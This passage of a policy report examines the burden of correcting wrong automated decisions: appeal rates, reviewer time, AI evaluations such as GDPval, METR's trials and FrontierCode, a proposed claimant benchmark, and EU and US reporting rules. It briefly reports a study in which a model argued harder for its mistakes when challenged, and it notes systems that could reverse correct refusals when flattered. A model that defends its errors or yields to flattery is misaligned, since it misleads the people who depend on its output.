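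Across the county, 13.4% of owners appealed and 50.4% of those got a reduction, which is about 6.8% of all owners. If we apply Liu's two differences to these averages, 8% of owners appeal and 58.1% of those succeed, which is about 4.7% of all owners. This rough calculation covers all owners, not only those whose homes the county had overvalued, but it shows how a group can win a larger share of its appeals and still get fewer corrections per owner.

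### Reviewers' time and appeals against correct decisions

Corrections take up the institution's time too. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a paper on using AI to help decide e-commerce appeals, analysed 27 cases. The 19 that ended in a reversal averaged 4.89 investigative steps, such as checking a record, compared with 2.00 for the other eight. The sample is tiny, but it makes sense that overturning a decision takes more work than leaving it in place. If so, an agency that rewards reviewers for closing cases quickly also gives them a reason not to find errors.

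Reviewers also have to deal with people who contest correct decisions. Suppose that Systems A and B each correctly refuse 2,000 people. Since appealing is easy at System A, 20% of them try it, compared with 2% at System B. If every appeal takes a reviewer three hours, the total costs are:

| Hours spent by | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| People with wrong decisions | 100 | 600 |
| People with correct decisions | 200 | 800 |
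| Reviewers | 1,800 | 210 |
| Total | 2,100 | 1,610 |

System A now takes 490 more hours than System B but leaves 70 fewer errors uncorrected. That is seven extra hours for each additional person who gets the right decision, a small burden if the alternative is losing a year of benefits. If a review took two hours instead of three, System A would take fewer hours overall than System B.

The total also doesn't show who does the work. Reviewers put in most of the hours at System A, while at System B almost 90% of the hours come from the people who appeal, who aren't paid.

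The hours that people spend contesting correct decisions aren't part of the burden of correction, because there is no error to correct. People still lose that time, though, and an agency could reduce the loss by explaining its decisions well enough for people to see when they have no case. The results should report these hours separately, which an auditor can do only by checking whether the contested decisions were correct.

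### One score or several?

A single score would make systems easier to rank. The simplest version would multiply the number of uncorrected errors by a weight in hours, then add the hours people spent. System A has fewer uncorrected errors than System B, and people who received wrong decisions from it spent fewer hours, so it does better on these two figures whatever the weight.

The weight given to an uncorrected error affects the ranking only when one system takes less of people's time and the other leaves fewer errors uncorrected. Suppose System C makes 100 errors, ten people spend four hours each contesting them, and five succeed. That takes 40 hours and leaves 95 errors uncorrected. System A takes 60 more hours but leaves 85 fewer errors, so it scores better if an uncorrected error counts for more than about 42 minutes (60 ÷ 85 = 0.71 hours). Few people who had lost a benefit would set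 the weight that low. Publishing this break-even point would often let people agree on which system is better without agreeing on an exact weight.

Comparing different kinds of decision is harder, because an uncorrected parking fine does less harm than a lost disability pension. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) make the related criticism that statistical measures of fairness don't specify how much harm a mistake does. They analyse the stakes of a decision, such as the size of a fine or benefit, separately from its accuracy. Converting everything into money would take some account of the stakes, but the result would depend heavily on the value assigned to an hour of someone's time, as the official burden estimates do.

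A combined score can also hide a poor result on the part that matters most to the people affected. Under the Contestability Assessment Score, for example, an organisation could get no points for ease of contestation and still score 0.93 out of 1. If a regulator wants a single score, it should also publish the separate figures so that readers can apply their own weights.

### How job seekers weigh appeals against accuracy

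Researchers can also study weights by asking people to choose between systems. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems differed at random in six ways:

- whether AI decided alone, screened applicants for a human or made suggestions to a human
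- whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants
- whether it gave a meaningful explanation
- whether applicants could ask for a human evaluation from the start
- whether a human would review a rejection on request, which amounts to an appeal
- whether it had an independent bias audit

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed people's choices:

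| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human involved in the decision | 27.2 |
| Appeal available | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

An appeal therefore had a little over half the effect of a 20-point cut in wrongful rejections. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the effects as exchange rates, so this doesn't show that job seekers would accept 11 more points of error in exchange for an appeal. Each figure is an average over people with different preferences, and nobody in the experiment had to give anything up to get an appeal.

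Surprisingly, participants valued appeals no more when errors were common. In the formulas above, appeals correct 10,000 × w × a × s errors, so they should be three times as useful at a 30% error rate as at 10% if a and s stay the same. Yet the effect of an appeal on people's choices changed by only 0.1 percentage points between those rates. The 90% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 2.2 points, within the 5 points that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, since 92% of participants correctly recalled that the error rate had varied.

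Job seekers may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect, whether or not they expect to need it. If so, a score based only on hours and uncorrected errors leaves out something people care about. But Wang and colleagues also suggest that people may lose faith in appeals when a system makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

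The experiment also can't show how much weight to give an hour of work or a month of waiting. Participants saw only whether an appeal was available, so a half-hour appeal that almost always works and a 20-hour appeal that often fails would have looked the same. A follow-up could vary the hours, the wait and the chance of success, as this experiment varied the error rate. It should include people who depend on benefits or medical treatment, because a rejected job seeker can apply to another employer, while someone refused a state benefit usually can't get it elsewhere.

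## Could an AI benchmark include it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. A few evaluations already measure some of the work of fixing a model's output, but they measure work done by users, who can edit the output themselves, so a benchmark for decision subjects would need a different design.

### Correcting machine translations

Translation companies have long paid people to correct machine translations, which is called post-editing. Researchers divide the effort into time, technical effort (mainly keystrokes) and mental effort, which they estimate from pauses in typing or from eye movements. An editor might need a minute to work out that a translated contract is missing the word "not", but only a second to type it.

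The standard measure, HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate), is the number of edits that turn the machine's translation into an acceptable one, divided by the number of words in the corrected version. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase. If an editor replaces two words, deletes one and moves a phrase to produce a 20-word sentence, the HTER is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%.

Because editors change only what is wrong, a good translation doesn't score badly for differing from somebody else's wording. But HTER leaves out time and mental effort. It also counts each edit equally, however much it changes the meaning, so in a 20-word sentence a missing "not" adds 5%, the same as a missing "very".

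### Checking and redoing office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of failed outputs across a much wider range of work. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own jobs. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

The experts took 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But somebody has to check the model's work, which took 109 minutes on average, and redo it if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore calculated:

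expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

Here w is the share of tasks on which the graders preferred the model's work, which was 39% for GPT-5. The model took about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This reduces the speed-up from 90-fold to 1.12-fold, or to 1.39-fold if the expert can ask the model to try again as often as necessary. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, repeated attempts would take more than twice as long as doing the task by hand.

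Newer models fail less often, but under the formula, 109 minutes of checking would limit the speed-up to a factor of about 3.6 even if the graders always preferred the model's work. As models improve, users' effort shifts from redoing work to looking for errors.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how long checking took but didn't observe anyone fixing the model's work. They may have overestimated the checking time, because graders had to compare at least two pieces of work. The formula assumes that the expert starts from scratch whenever the model doesn't win, but graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable though weaker than the expert's. They rated it bad or catastrophic only about 29% of the time. If experts redid only that share of the non-winning work, about 18% of all tasks, the speed-up would be roughly 2.2. The estimated burden depends heavily on how good an output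 must be for someone to accept it.

### Timing programmers

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has timed people doing their own work. In its first trial, in early 2025, it randomly allowed or banned AI for each task that experienced open-source developers planned to do. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

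METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers couldn't say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the AI was running.

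Asking people to estimate the effect afterwards isn't a good substitute. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had misjudged such effects before. METR (2026) also used a language model to estimate the time saved in seven employees' coding sessions, based on 5,305 transcripts. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

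The trials measure effort but don't isolate the effort of correction. If AI saves a developer an hour of typing and she then spends 50 minutes fixing its bugs, METR's data shows only that she finished ten minutes sooner. To measure the burden of correction, the researchers would have to separately log what she does after the first output.

### Acceptable code and damaged documents

Most coding benchmarks run automated tests on a model's code, but code that passes may still need work. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The changes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The models had no chance to revise their code after feedback, so we don't know how much more work the rejected changes needed.

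*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around a maintainer's decision whether to accept a change into their project. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a harder version. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria they would use to make that decision. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. At the October release, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, while Kimi K3 scored 17.7%.

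FrontierCode measures whether a change is acceptable, but not how much effort it would take to fix. A change that a maintainer could repair in two minutes can get the same zero as one that needs a complete rewrite.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much 19 models damaged documents while editing them. They gave each model pairs of instructions that, if followed correctly, would restore the original document, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files back in date order. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average for all 19 was 50%.

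About 80% of this damage came from sudden failures that each lost at least ten percentage points in one pair of edits. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly changed it. A wrong amount in a ledger is harder to spot than a missing page, so the errors of better models could be rarer but take longer to find.

Laban and colleagues didn't measure how long the damage would take to repair. Repair can take seconds if someone notices the damage immediately and restores the previous version, but it may take days if an accountant discovers it at the end of the year. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and warns against treating it as a measure of user outcomes. Real products can reduce the damage by checking each step.

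| Evaluation | What it records | Does it measure the effort of correction? |
|---|---|---|
| HTER | Edits that make a translation acceptable | Partly: edits, but not time or thought |
| GDPval | Time spent checking, plus an assumed time for redoing | Partly: nobody was timed fixing an output |
| METR's trials | Total time for a task with and without AI | Yes, but mixed with all the other work |
| Delegated document work | Share of the content that survives | No, only damage |
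| FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether a maintainer would accept a change | No, only acceptability |

When a user misses an AI system's error, someone else may have to deal with it. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 employees at a power company's call centre, where AI filled in forms during calls. The employees had to trim and correct the text, and one thought that typing it herself might have been faster. The software also chose the power supply unit from the customer's address, and that choice affected where the job went next. If an employee overlooked a wrong unit, the customer might have to call again, and none of the evaluations in the table would count that second call.

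### Appeals in measures of responsible AI

*Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of fairness, transparency and other ethical principles from 257 papers published between 2011 and 2023. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 categories of these measures, including unequal outcomes, the risk of privacy attacks and energy use. None of the categories is about appeals or the reversal of wrong decisions.

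The closest categories concern people's perceptions. Some measures of perceived fairness cover whether people understand how a decision was made, and others cover how much control they feel they have over the outcome. A claimant could rate both highly and still spend six months on an appeal.

A measure of appeals could still be listed among the 791 entries under another heading. The dataset also covers only computing research, so it leaves out most work on administrative burden, and it ends before the Contestability Assessment Score appeared in 2025. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2024) have since published the data behind *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a study that included contestability. But it again examined how fair people find a decision, not what they have to do to reverse it.

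What the measures examine helps explain the gap. About 57% assess the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while only 25% assess the interaction between a user and the output. Decision subjects often never use the system. Many of the measures also describe a single moment, but an evaluator has to follow a case for weeks or months to measure the time to correction.

### Tests of customer-service agents

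Customer service is probably the closest field with benchmarks. In τ-bench, which appeared in 2024, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent being tested has the company's policy and can change bookings and orders. The score depends on whether the company's database is correct at the end of the conversation, and repeated runs show whether the agent succeeds every time.

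Checking the database is a good way to score corrections too, because an agent can promise a refund without issuing one. But τ-bench doesn't score the customer's effort, so an agent that needs twelve messages to change a booking gets the same credit as one that needs two.

SecondChance, the benchmark for agents that repair their own mistakes, is closer in subject but also scores only the agent. *Reviewing the Reviewer*, which covers e-commerce appeals, counted the reviewer's steps but not the seller's or the buyer's. A benchmark for decision subjects would need the simulated customer, the database check, and a record of everything the person had to do.

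### A benchmark for decision subjects

The following design, like the formulas for hours and uncorrected errors, is an illustration. It uses 200 refused applications for a childcare subsidy. In 100 of them, the testers have planted an error that makes the refusal wrong, such as counting another person's wages, spreading a year's income evenly over every month, or overlooking a document in the first decision. The other 100 refusals are correct.

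Every system starts with the same 200 refusals, even if it would have decided some of them differently. If each system were tested on its own errors, an accurate system would have only a few difficult ones and an inaccurate system would have many easy ones, so their results wouldn't be comparable.

The testers need to check the answers carefully. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the real project accepted. For benefits cases, they must confirm that each planted error changes the result, since most of the errors in California's unemployment refusals did not.

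#### The claimants

Each claimant, played by a person or a language model, has a sheet that lists her true circumstances, the documents she has at home, and how long it would take to get others. Downloading bank statements might take ten minutes, a phone call half an hour, and a letter from an unknown employer two hours of work and a three-week wait. She has a limited number of hours and gives up when they run out.

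A claimant knows only what the refusal letter contains, so some appeals will be vague or incomplete. This could affect the results a lot. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions for their tasks to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

#### The review channel

The system being tested writes the refusal letter, answers questions, requests documents, rules on the appeal and updates the records. It can also query a simulated tax office and write to employers. If a claimant points out that she has never lived in the town where she supposedly worked, a good system would look into the wages itself rather than ask her for twelve bank statements.

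Disputes should run for several rounds, because short tests can be misleading. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two edits. After 20 edits, Kimi K2.5 had preserved 64% and GPT-5 48%. A system that handles one letter well could lose track of the evidence by the fifth.

#### The scores

The testers would report the hours each claimant spent, the number of times she had to contact the system, and the number of errors that remained. They would check for remaining errors after the next monthly run and in every database that had copied the wrong record. FrontierCode similarly requires a model to fix both instances of a bug that exists in two places, even if the instructions mention only one.

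The results should cover claimants with different amounts of patience. Suppose that two systems produce these results for the 100 wrong refusals:

| Most hours a claimant will spend | Errors System X corrects | Errors System Y corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 10 |
| 5 | 85 | 40 |
| 20 | 90 | 95 |

System Y corrects the most errors if everyone is willing to spend 20 hours. But among people who stop after five hours, it leaves 60 errors uncorrected, compared with 15 for System X. A test whose claimants never give up would rank System Y above System X, which is the wrong order for most real populations.

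The test needs the 100 correct refusals because a system could otherwise get a misleadingly good result by approving everyone who complained. It would correct all the planted errors within minutes, but it would also reverse every correct refusal. Some of the correctly refused claimants should insist, flatter the system or send documents that prove nothing, and the testers should report how often the system reverses a correct refusal in response.

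Systems can also fail by defending their errors when users challenge them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model tried to persuade them that it was right. The article also mentions the familiar chatbot that agrees it was wrong and then makes another error. Neither response helps a claimant if her record stays the same, so a benchmark should count only a change to the record.

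#### People or simulations?

Using language models as simulated claimants would let testers run thousands of disputes cheaply. But a model doesn't feel ashamed or have to phone during a lunch break, and it can understand a letter full of legal references that would defeat many people. A simulation could therefore make a system look much easier to deal with than it is for people.

Testers could check for this by giving some of the same cases to people. GDPval made a similar comparison and found that its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Here, testers should compare where claimants get stuck and when they stop, and should include people who read slowly or have little experience with forms.

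Paid participants aren't perfect substitutes for real claimants either, because they lose nothing if an appeal fails and an hourly wage gives them a reason to continue. The testers would have to base the patience limits on when real claimants give up, which they could learn by surveying everyone an agency refused. Without that data, they could still compare systems at each limit, but they couldn't predict how many errors would remain at a real agency.

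### Does the burden belong to the model or the institution?

The main objection to such a benchmark is that most of the burden comes from deadlines, staffing and law, which no test of a model includes. Much of the evidence supports this. A better model wouldn't have given people in Michigan more than ten days to reply, hired more staff for the Dutch compensation scheme or made platforms send content to Appeals Centre Europe.

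The law can even determine whether a refusal counts as an error. A benchmark scores systems against the rules, so it can't detect a bad rule. If testers had based the benchmark's answers on the Dutch courts' earlier reading of the childcare benefit rules, a system could have earned a perfect score while demanding full repayment over small mistakes.

Software's share of the burden can still be large. The invented childcare case took 195 days, which divide up as follows:

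| Stage | Days | Could better software have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the refusal letter | 9 | Perhaps slightly |
| Finding out the reason | 11 | Yes, by naming the warehouse in the letter |
| Collecting proof | 14 | Partly |
| Waiting for an official's review | 56 | No, unless software did the review |
| Appealing to the outside panel | 70 | Yes, if it had shown the official that the wages were probably someone else's |
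| Getting paid after winning | 35 | Yes, by correcting the wage record |

Clear reasons and a corrected record would have saved about 46 days, or 24% of the total. If the software had also helped the official reach the right decision, the outside appeal would have been unnecessary and the saving would have been 116 days, or 59%. The case is invented, so these figures show only that the answer can depend on what the software does during the review as well as in the first decision.

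Testers could measure the effects of the model and the rules by changing one at a time. They could run five models under the same rules, then run each model under different rules, such as allowing ten or sixty days to reply, or requiring the agency to look for evidence. If changing the model alters the number of uncorrected errors by 5 in 100 and changing the rules alters it by 40, the objection is right about that kind of decision. The two may also interact, since requiring a search for evidence achieves little if the model searches badly.

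A similar test could cover a whole procedure rather than a model, and so include software that has no conversation with anyone. Robodebt applied fixed rules, so a benchmark for language models would have missed it. But testers could have tried its letters and response procedure on claimants with irregular earnings and no payslips from five years earlier. Most would have failed to clear themselves, and the government would have had that evidence before it sent out real debt notices.

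#### Dividing the work between benchmarks and audits

A benchmark can test what the model contributes to the burden, starting with the reasons it gives for its decisions. Testers can show a refusal letter written by the model to people who know nothing else about the case and ask what they would have to prove to overturn the refusal. If only three in ten name the right fact, the letter is a poor basis for an appeal, even if it is accurate.

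They can also test whether a reviewer who receives the file can find which data counted against the claimant and where it came from. This would expose systems that, like the one for US veterans' families, leave out facts already accepted in a person's favour. Finally, they can add one valid piece of evidence to a file and check that the system changes its answer, then add an irrelevant one and check that it doesn't.

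Field trials and audits have to measure what a benchmark leaves out, including how long letters take to arrive, whether staff read the evidence and when the money is paid. These studies, which plant errors in an agency's test files or offer help to randomly chosen applicants, are slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and each covers only one agency.

Testers also need to check benchmark scores against those field results. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had linked a measurement of one component, such as a model, to harm that users experienced. A correction benchmark could have the same weakness. If systems with good scores don't lead to faster corrections at real agencies, the testers have probably given their claimants too much patience or their review channel too much authority.

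When the benchmark predicts how systems rank in the field, the difference between its figures and the field results is also useful. Suppose claimants need half an hour to correct a planted wage error in the benchmark and twelve hours to correct the same kind of error at an agency using the same system. Most of the extra time probably comes from the agency's procedures, so changing those would help more than buying a better model.

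## Who must already report it, and can the figures be gamed?

Online platforms in the EU and many US health insurers already have to publish figures on how they correct their decisions. The figures cover reversals and some waiting times, but not the hours people spend contesting a decision or the documents they have to supply. Neither set of rules covers agencies that pay benefits such as childcare subsidies.

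### The EU Digital Services Act

The DSA's reporting duties are in several articles, whose wording the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*:

- Article 15(1)(d) covers complaints to the platform itself. The platform must report how many it received, what they were about, what it decided, how many decisions it reversed and "the median time needed for taking those decisions".
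- Article 15(1)(e) covers software. The platform must give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of its automated tools.
- Article 24(1)(a) covers outside dispute bodies. The platform must report the number of disputes, their outcomes, the median time they took and the share of rulings it implemented.
- Article 42(2)(c) requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy figures by each official EU language.

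Platforms used to choose their own formats, but they now have to fill in a template from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which applies to data from July 2025 onwards. The first reports in this format came out in February 2026. For each type of complaint, such as those about removed posts or closed accounts, the platform enters the total number of complaints, how many decisions were upheld, partly reversed or reversed, and the median time in hours.

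The template also removes an ambiguity in Meta's older reports, because the percentage of outside rulings implemented now counts only rulings against the platform.

The reported time for a complaint runs from when the user sends it to when the platform tells her its decision. If the platform then takes another month to reopen her account, that month isn't counted. Under the same template, the time for reports of illegal content runs until the platform has acted on them, and the time for government orders runs until it has carried them out. The Commission could measure the time to correction much better by counting complaints until the platform has carried out its decision, though the count would still start at the complaint rather than at the wrong decision.

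The template records how many measures software took alone but, like Meta's older reports, doesn't separate complaints about them from complaints about human decisions.

#### How reliable are the first reports?

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first harmonised reports from eight social media platforms. Most platforms claimed nearly perfect accuracy. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its moderation of users' content but a recall of 0.15%, which means its tools found fewer than two in every thousand posts that broke the rules. Both figures can be true, because if only 1% of posts break the rules, software that never removes anything is 99% accurate.

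People whose posts a platform has wrongly removed would learn more from precision, the share of removals that were right. Facebook reported 96%, so about four in every hundred removals were wrong. Meta had earlier reported that it reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram. The closeness of the two rates may be a coincidence, but if Meta calculates precision from its reversals, the figure leaves out every uncorrected error. Making it harder to complain would then make the software look more precise.

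Only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which would combine French and Dutch speakers in Belgium.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the individual records that platforms send to the DSA Transparency Database. The counts were close for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. But YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, excluding advertisements, and the database held only about 170,000. Dividing YouTube's complaints by the database count would give an appeal rate about 175 times as high as dividing them by the reported count. The mismatch doesn't prove that YouTube was hiding anything. For X, which had even larger gaps, Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams handle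 the reports and the database.

### US prior authorization figures

The US regulation, which CMS issued in 2024, covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for children and the Marketplaces that the federal government runs. Each year, according to KFF, insurers must publish the following on their websites:

- the share of requests they approved and refused, with urgent requests shown separately
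- the share of standard requests they approved after an appeal
- the share of requests they approved after extending the time for review
- the average and median time from a request to the first decision

Reporting the number of appeals is optional, as is reporting the results of appeals over urgent requests, even though those patients are least able to wait. An insurer that reports approving 0% of requests after appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. Medicare Advantage insurers send the government counts of refusals and appeals under an older requirement, but readers can't get an appeal rate for Medicaid or the Marketplaces from the figures the new rule requires.

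CMS is trying to close some of these gaps. In July 2026 it published a new template for the 2027 reporting period, in which it expects insurers to include the underlying numbers but still doesn't require them. A proposed rule from 2026 would require the numbers and add the share of requests still refused after an appeal. The changes KFF describes don't include reporting how long an appeal takes.

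The regulation also doesn't require separate figures for decisions that software influenced. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI. Those figures would show how common automation is, but not whether patients win appeals more often when software contributed to the refusal. No public figures on prior authorization exist for health plans that private employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with insurance through their jobs.

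### NIST's voluntary framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already treats appeals as part of a system's performance. Under its Measure 3.3, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*, organisations should let users and affected communities appeal outcomes, and should integrate these processes into "AI system evaluation metrics".

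NIST suggests analysing the "type and rate of end user appeal requests and results" and measuring whether people know they can give feedback. An insurer that did both would find out whether members who don't appeal accept their refusals or don't know they can appeal.

The framework gives no formulas, and an organisation can follow it without publishing anything. An organisation could also interpret "end users" to suit itself. A benefits agency, for example, could count the errors its caseworkers report in the software and leave out claimants' appeals, although the measure itself also covers affected communities.

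### Rights without figures

Other laws let people challenge a decision or find out more about it, but don't require anyone to measure how well this works. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation that relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision must let them ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The article may not apply if an official makes the final decision based on a program's advice.

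Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could make it easier to find out what went wrong, but the article doesn't give them a right to have the decision reversed.

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, note that European laws such as the GDPR provide for explanation and contestation but give no guidelines for turning these into concrete system requirements. An organisation can therefore comply with Article 22 without knowing how many people used it or how long they waited. The 14 experts they interviewed also pointed out that explanation and contestation are ineffective when the policy behind a system conflicts with people's rights. The Dutch parents faced this problem while the courts accepted the demand for full repayment.

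The GDPR and the AI Act may have been amended since they were adopted. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied November 2025 proposals to amend both, so anyone relying on either article should check the text now in force.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes a 2024 memo from the White House's budget office that required US federal agencies to provide human consideration and remedies when AI affected people's rights. The office replaced it in April 2025 with a memo on "high-impact" AI, which also calls for human review and a chance to appeal. Neither memo requires agencies to publish appeal rates or waiting times.

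#### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. The new law, SB 26-189, is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

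Colorado's amended AI law will require banks to tell customers when they use AI in decisions about them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A customer refused because of somebody else's debt could then see the debt and dispute it. None of these duties would require banks to publish how many customers tried to correct something, or how many succeeded.

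The state was still writing the detailed rules in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies need at least another year. The attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", a standard Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around. Consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, want stronger rules.

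Crenshaw also wants the state to treat violations as knowing or repeated only if they are systemic or uncorrected, not isolated errors. The distinction is reasonable, but the state would need figures on corrections to apply it. If a bank fails to correct the same mistake for 500 customers and nobody counts the cases together, they could look like 500 isolated errors.

### What the rules leave out

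| Measure | DSA | US prior authorization rule | NIST framework (voluntary) | GDPR, AI Act, US federal memos, Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | Can be estimated from published counts | No, counts are optional | Suggested | No |
| Overturn rate | Yes | Yes, for standard requests | Suggested | No |
| Time to ruling on an appeal | Yes, as a median | No, only time to the first decision | No | No |
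| Time to actual correction | No | No | No | No |
| The person's hours | No | No | No | No |
| Documents demanded | No | No | No | No |

The last three rows, which make up most of the burden of correction, are empty. The nearest substitutes are the share of outside rulings that are implemented, reported under the DSA, which shows whether a correction happened but not when, and the US estimates of paperwork hours, which cover forms rather than whole disputes.

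The rules also don't require anyone to check a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. So even the DSA figures, which are the most complete, can't show how many errors remain uncorrected.

### Fewer appeals through hidden routes

An organisation can improve several of these figures by making its appeal form hard to find. Suppose an agency receives 600 appeals a month and takes 20 days to rule on each. If it moves the form to a page few people can find, appeals might fall to 100 a month and the wait to three days. The appeal rate and the time to ruling would both look better, but 500 people a month would have lost their chance of a correction.

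Regulators have found obstacles of this kind, but not proof that anyone built them to improve statistics. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to let users challenge its moderation decisions effectively. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that neither Facebook nor Instagram appeared to let people add explanations or evidence to an appeal. The Commission also criticised "dark patterns", or deceptive designs, in Meta's tools for reporting illegal content.

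On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the company has four months to simplify reporting and appeals. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool within two clicks, down from 11 to 20. These counts are for reporting illegal content, so they don't show how hard it was to appeal a removal.

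Meta's appeals also show a weakness in counting documents. A form with no space for evidence requires no documents, so its burden would look very light, but the user can't send the one photo or message that would prove her right. Reports should therefore state whether people can submit evidence as well as how much they must submit.

The best safeguard against hidden appeal routes is to have outsiders file test appeals, as in a sludge audit. Organisations should also ask a sample of people they refused whether they knew they could appeal. NIST suggests something similar.

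Organisations can hide the figures as well as the appeal route. KFF couldn't find the Marketplace figures for CVS, one of the largest insurers. Under CMS's 2026 guidance, figures don't count as publicly accessible if people can't reach them by browsing the insurer's website normally.

### Shorter waits on paper

An agency could make its appeals look faster by restarting the clock whenever it asks for another document. Suppose a woman appeals on 1 March. On 20 March the agency asks for a bank statement. The statement arrives on 10 April, and the agency rules on 15 April. She has waited 45 days, but an agency that starts counting when the file is complete would report five.

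Insurers could ask for records just to restart the clock, but this tactic hasn't been documented. HHS OIG found that insurers have asked for records doctors had already sent, but that doesn't show their motive. WISeR's resubmissions carry a similar risk. If each one counts as a new request, three quick refusals followed by an approval would appear as four fast decisions instead of one slow one.

The US figure on extended reviews would include only some of these delays, because it covers only requests the insurer eventually approved. If an insurer extended 100 reviews and then refused 90 of the requests, the figure would include only ten.

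To prevent this, the clock should run without pauses until the error is corrected, and requests for documents should be reported separately. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also recommends short, published deadlines and not treating silence as a refusal. A stricter rule would decide for the appellant when the organisation misses its deadline, but some weak appeals would then succeed.

Medians can hide long waits even when platforms measure response times accurately. If a platform answers 51 of 100 complaints within an hour and the other 49 after six months, its median is still no more than an hour. Under the DSA template, platforms can also leave out complaints that end without a decision, for instance because the user withdrew. The median could therefore exclude someone who gives up after five months. Reporting open and abandoned complaints alongside the median would expose both problems.

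### Reversing every appeal

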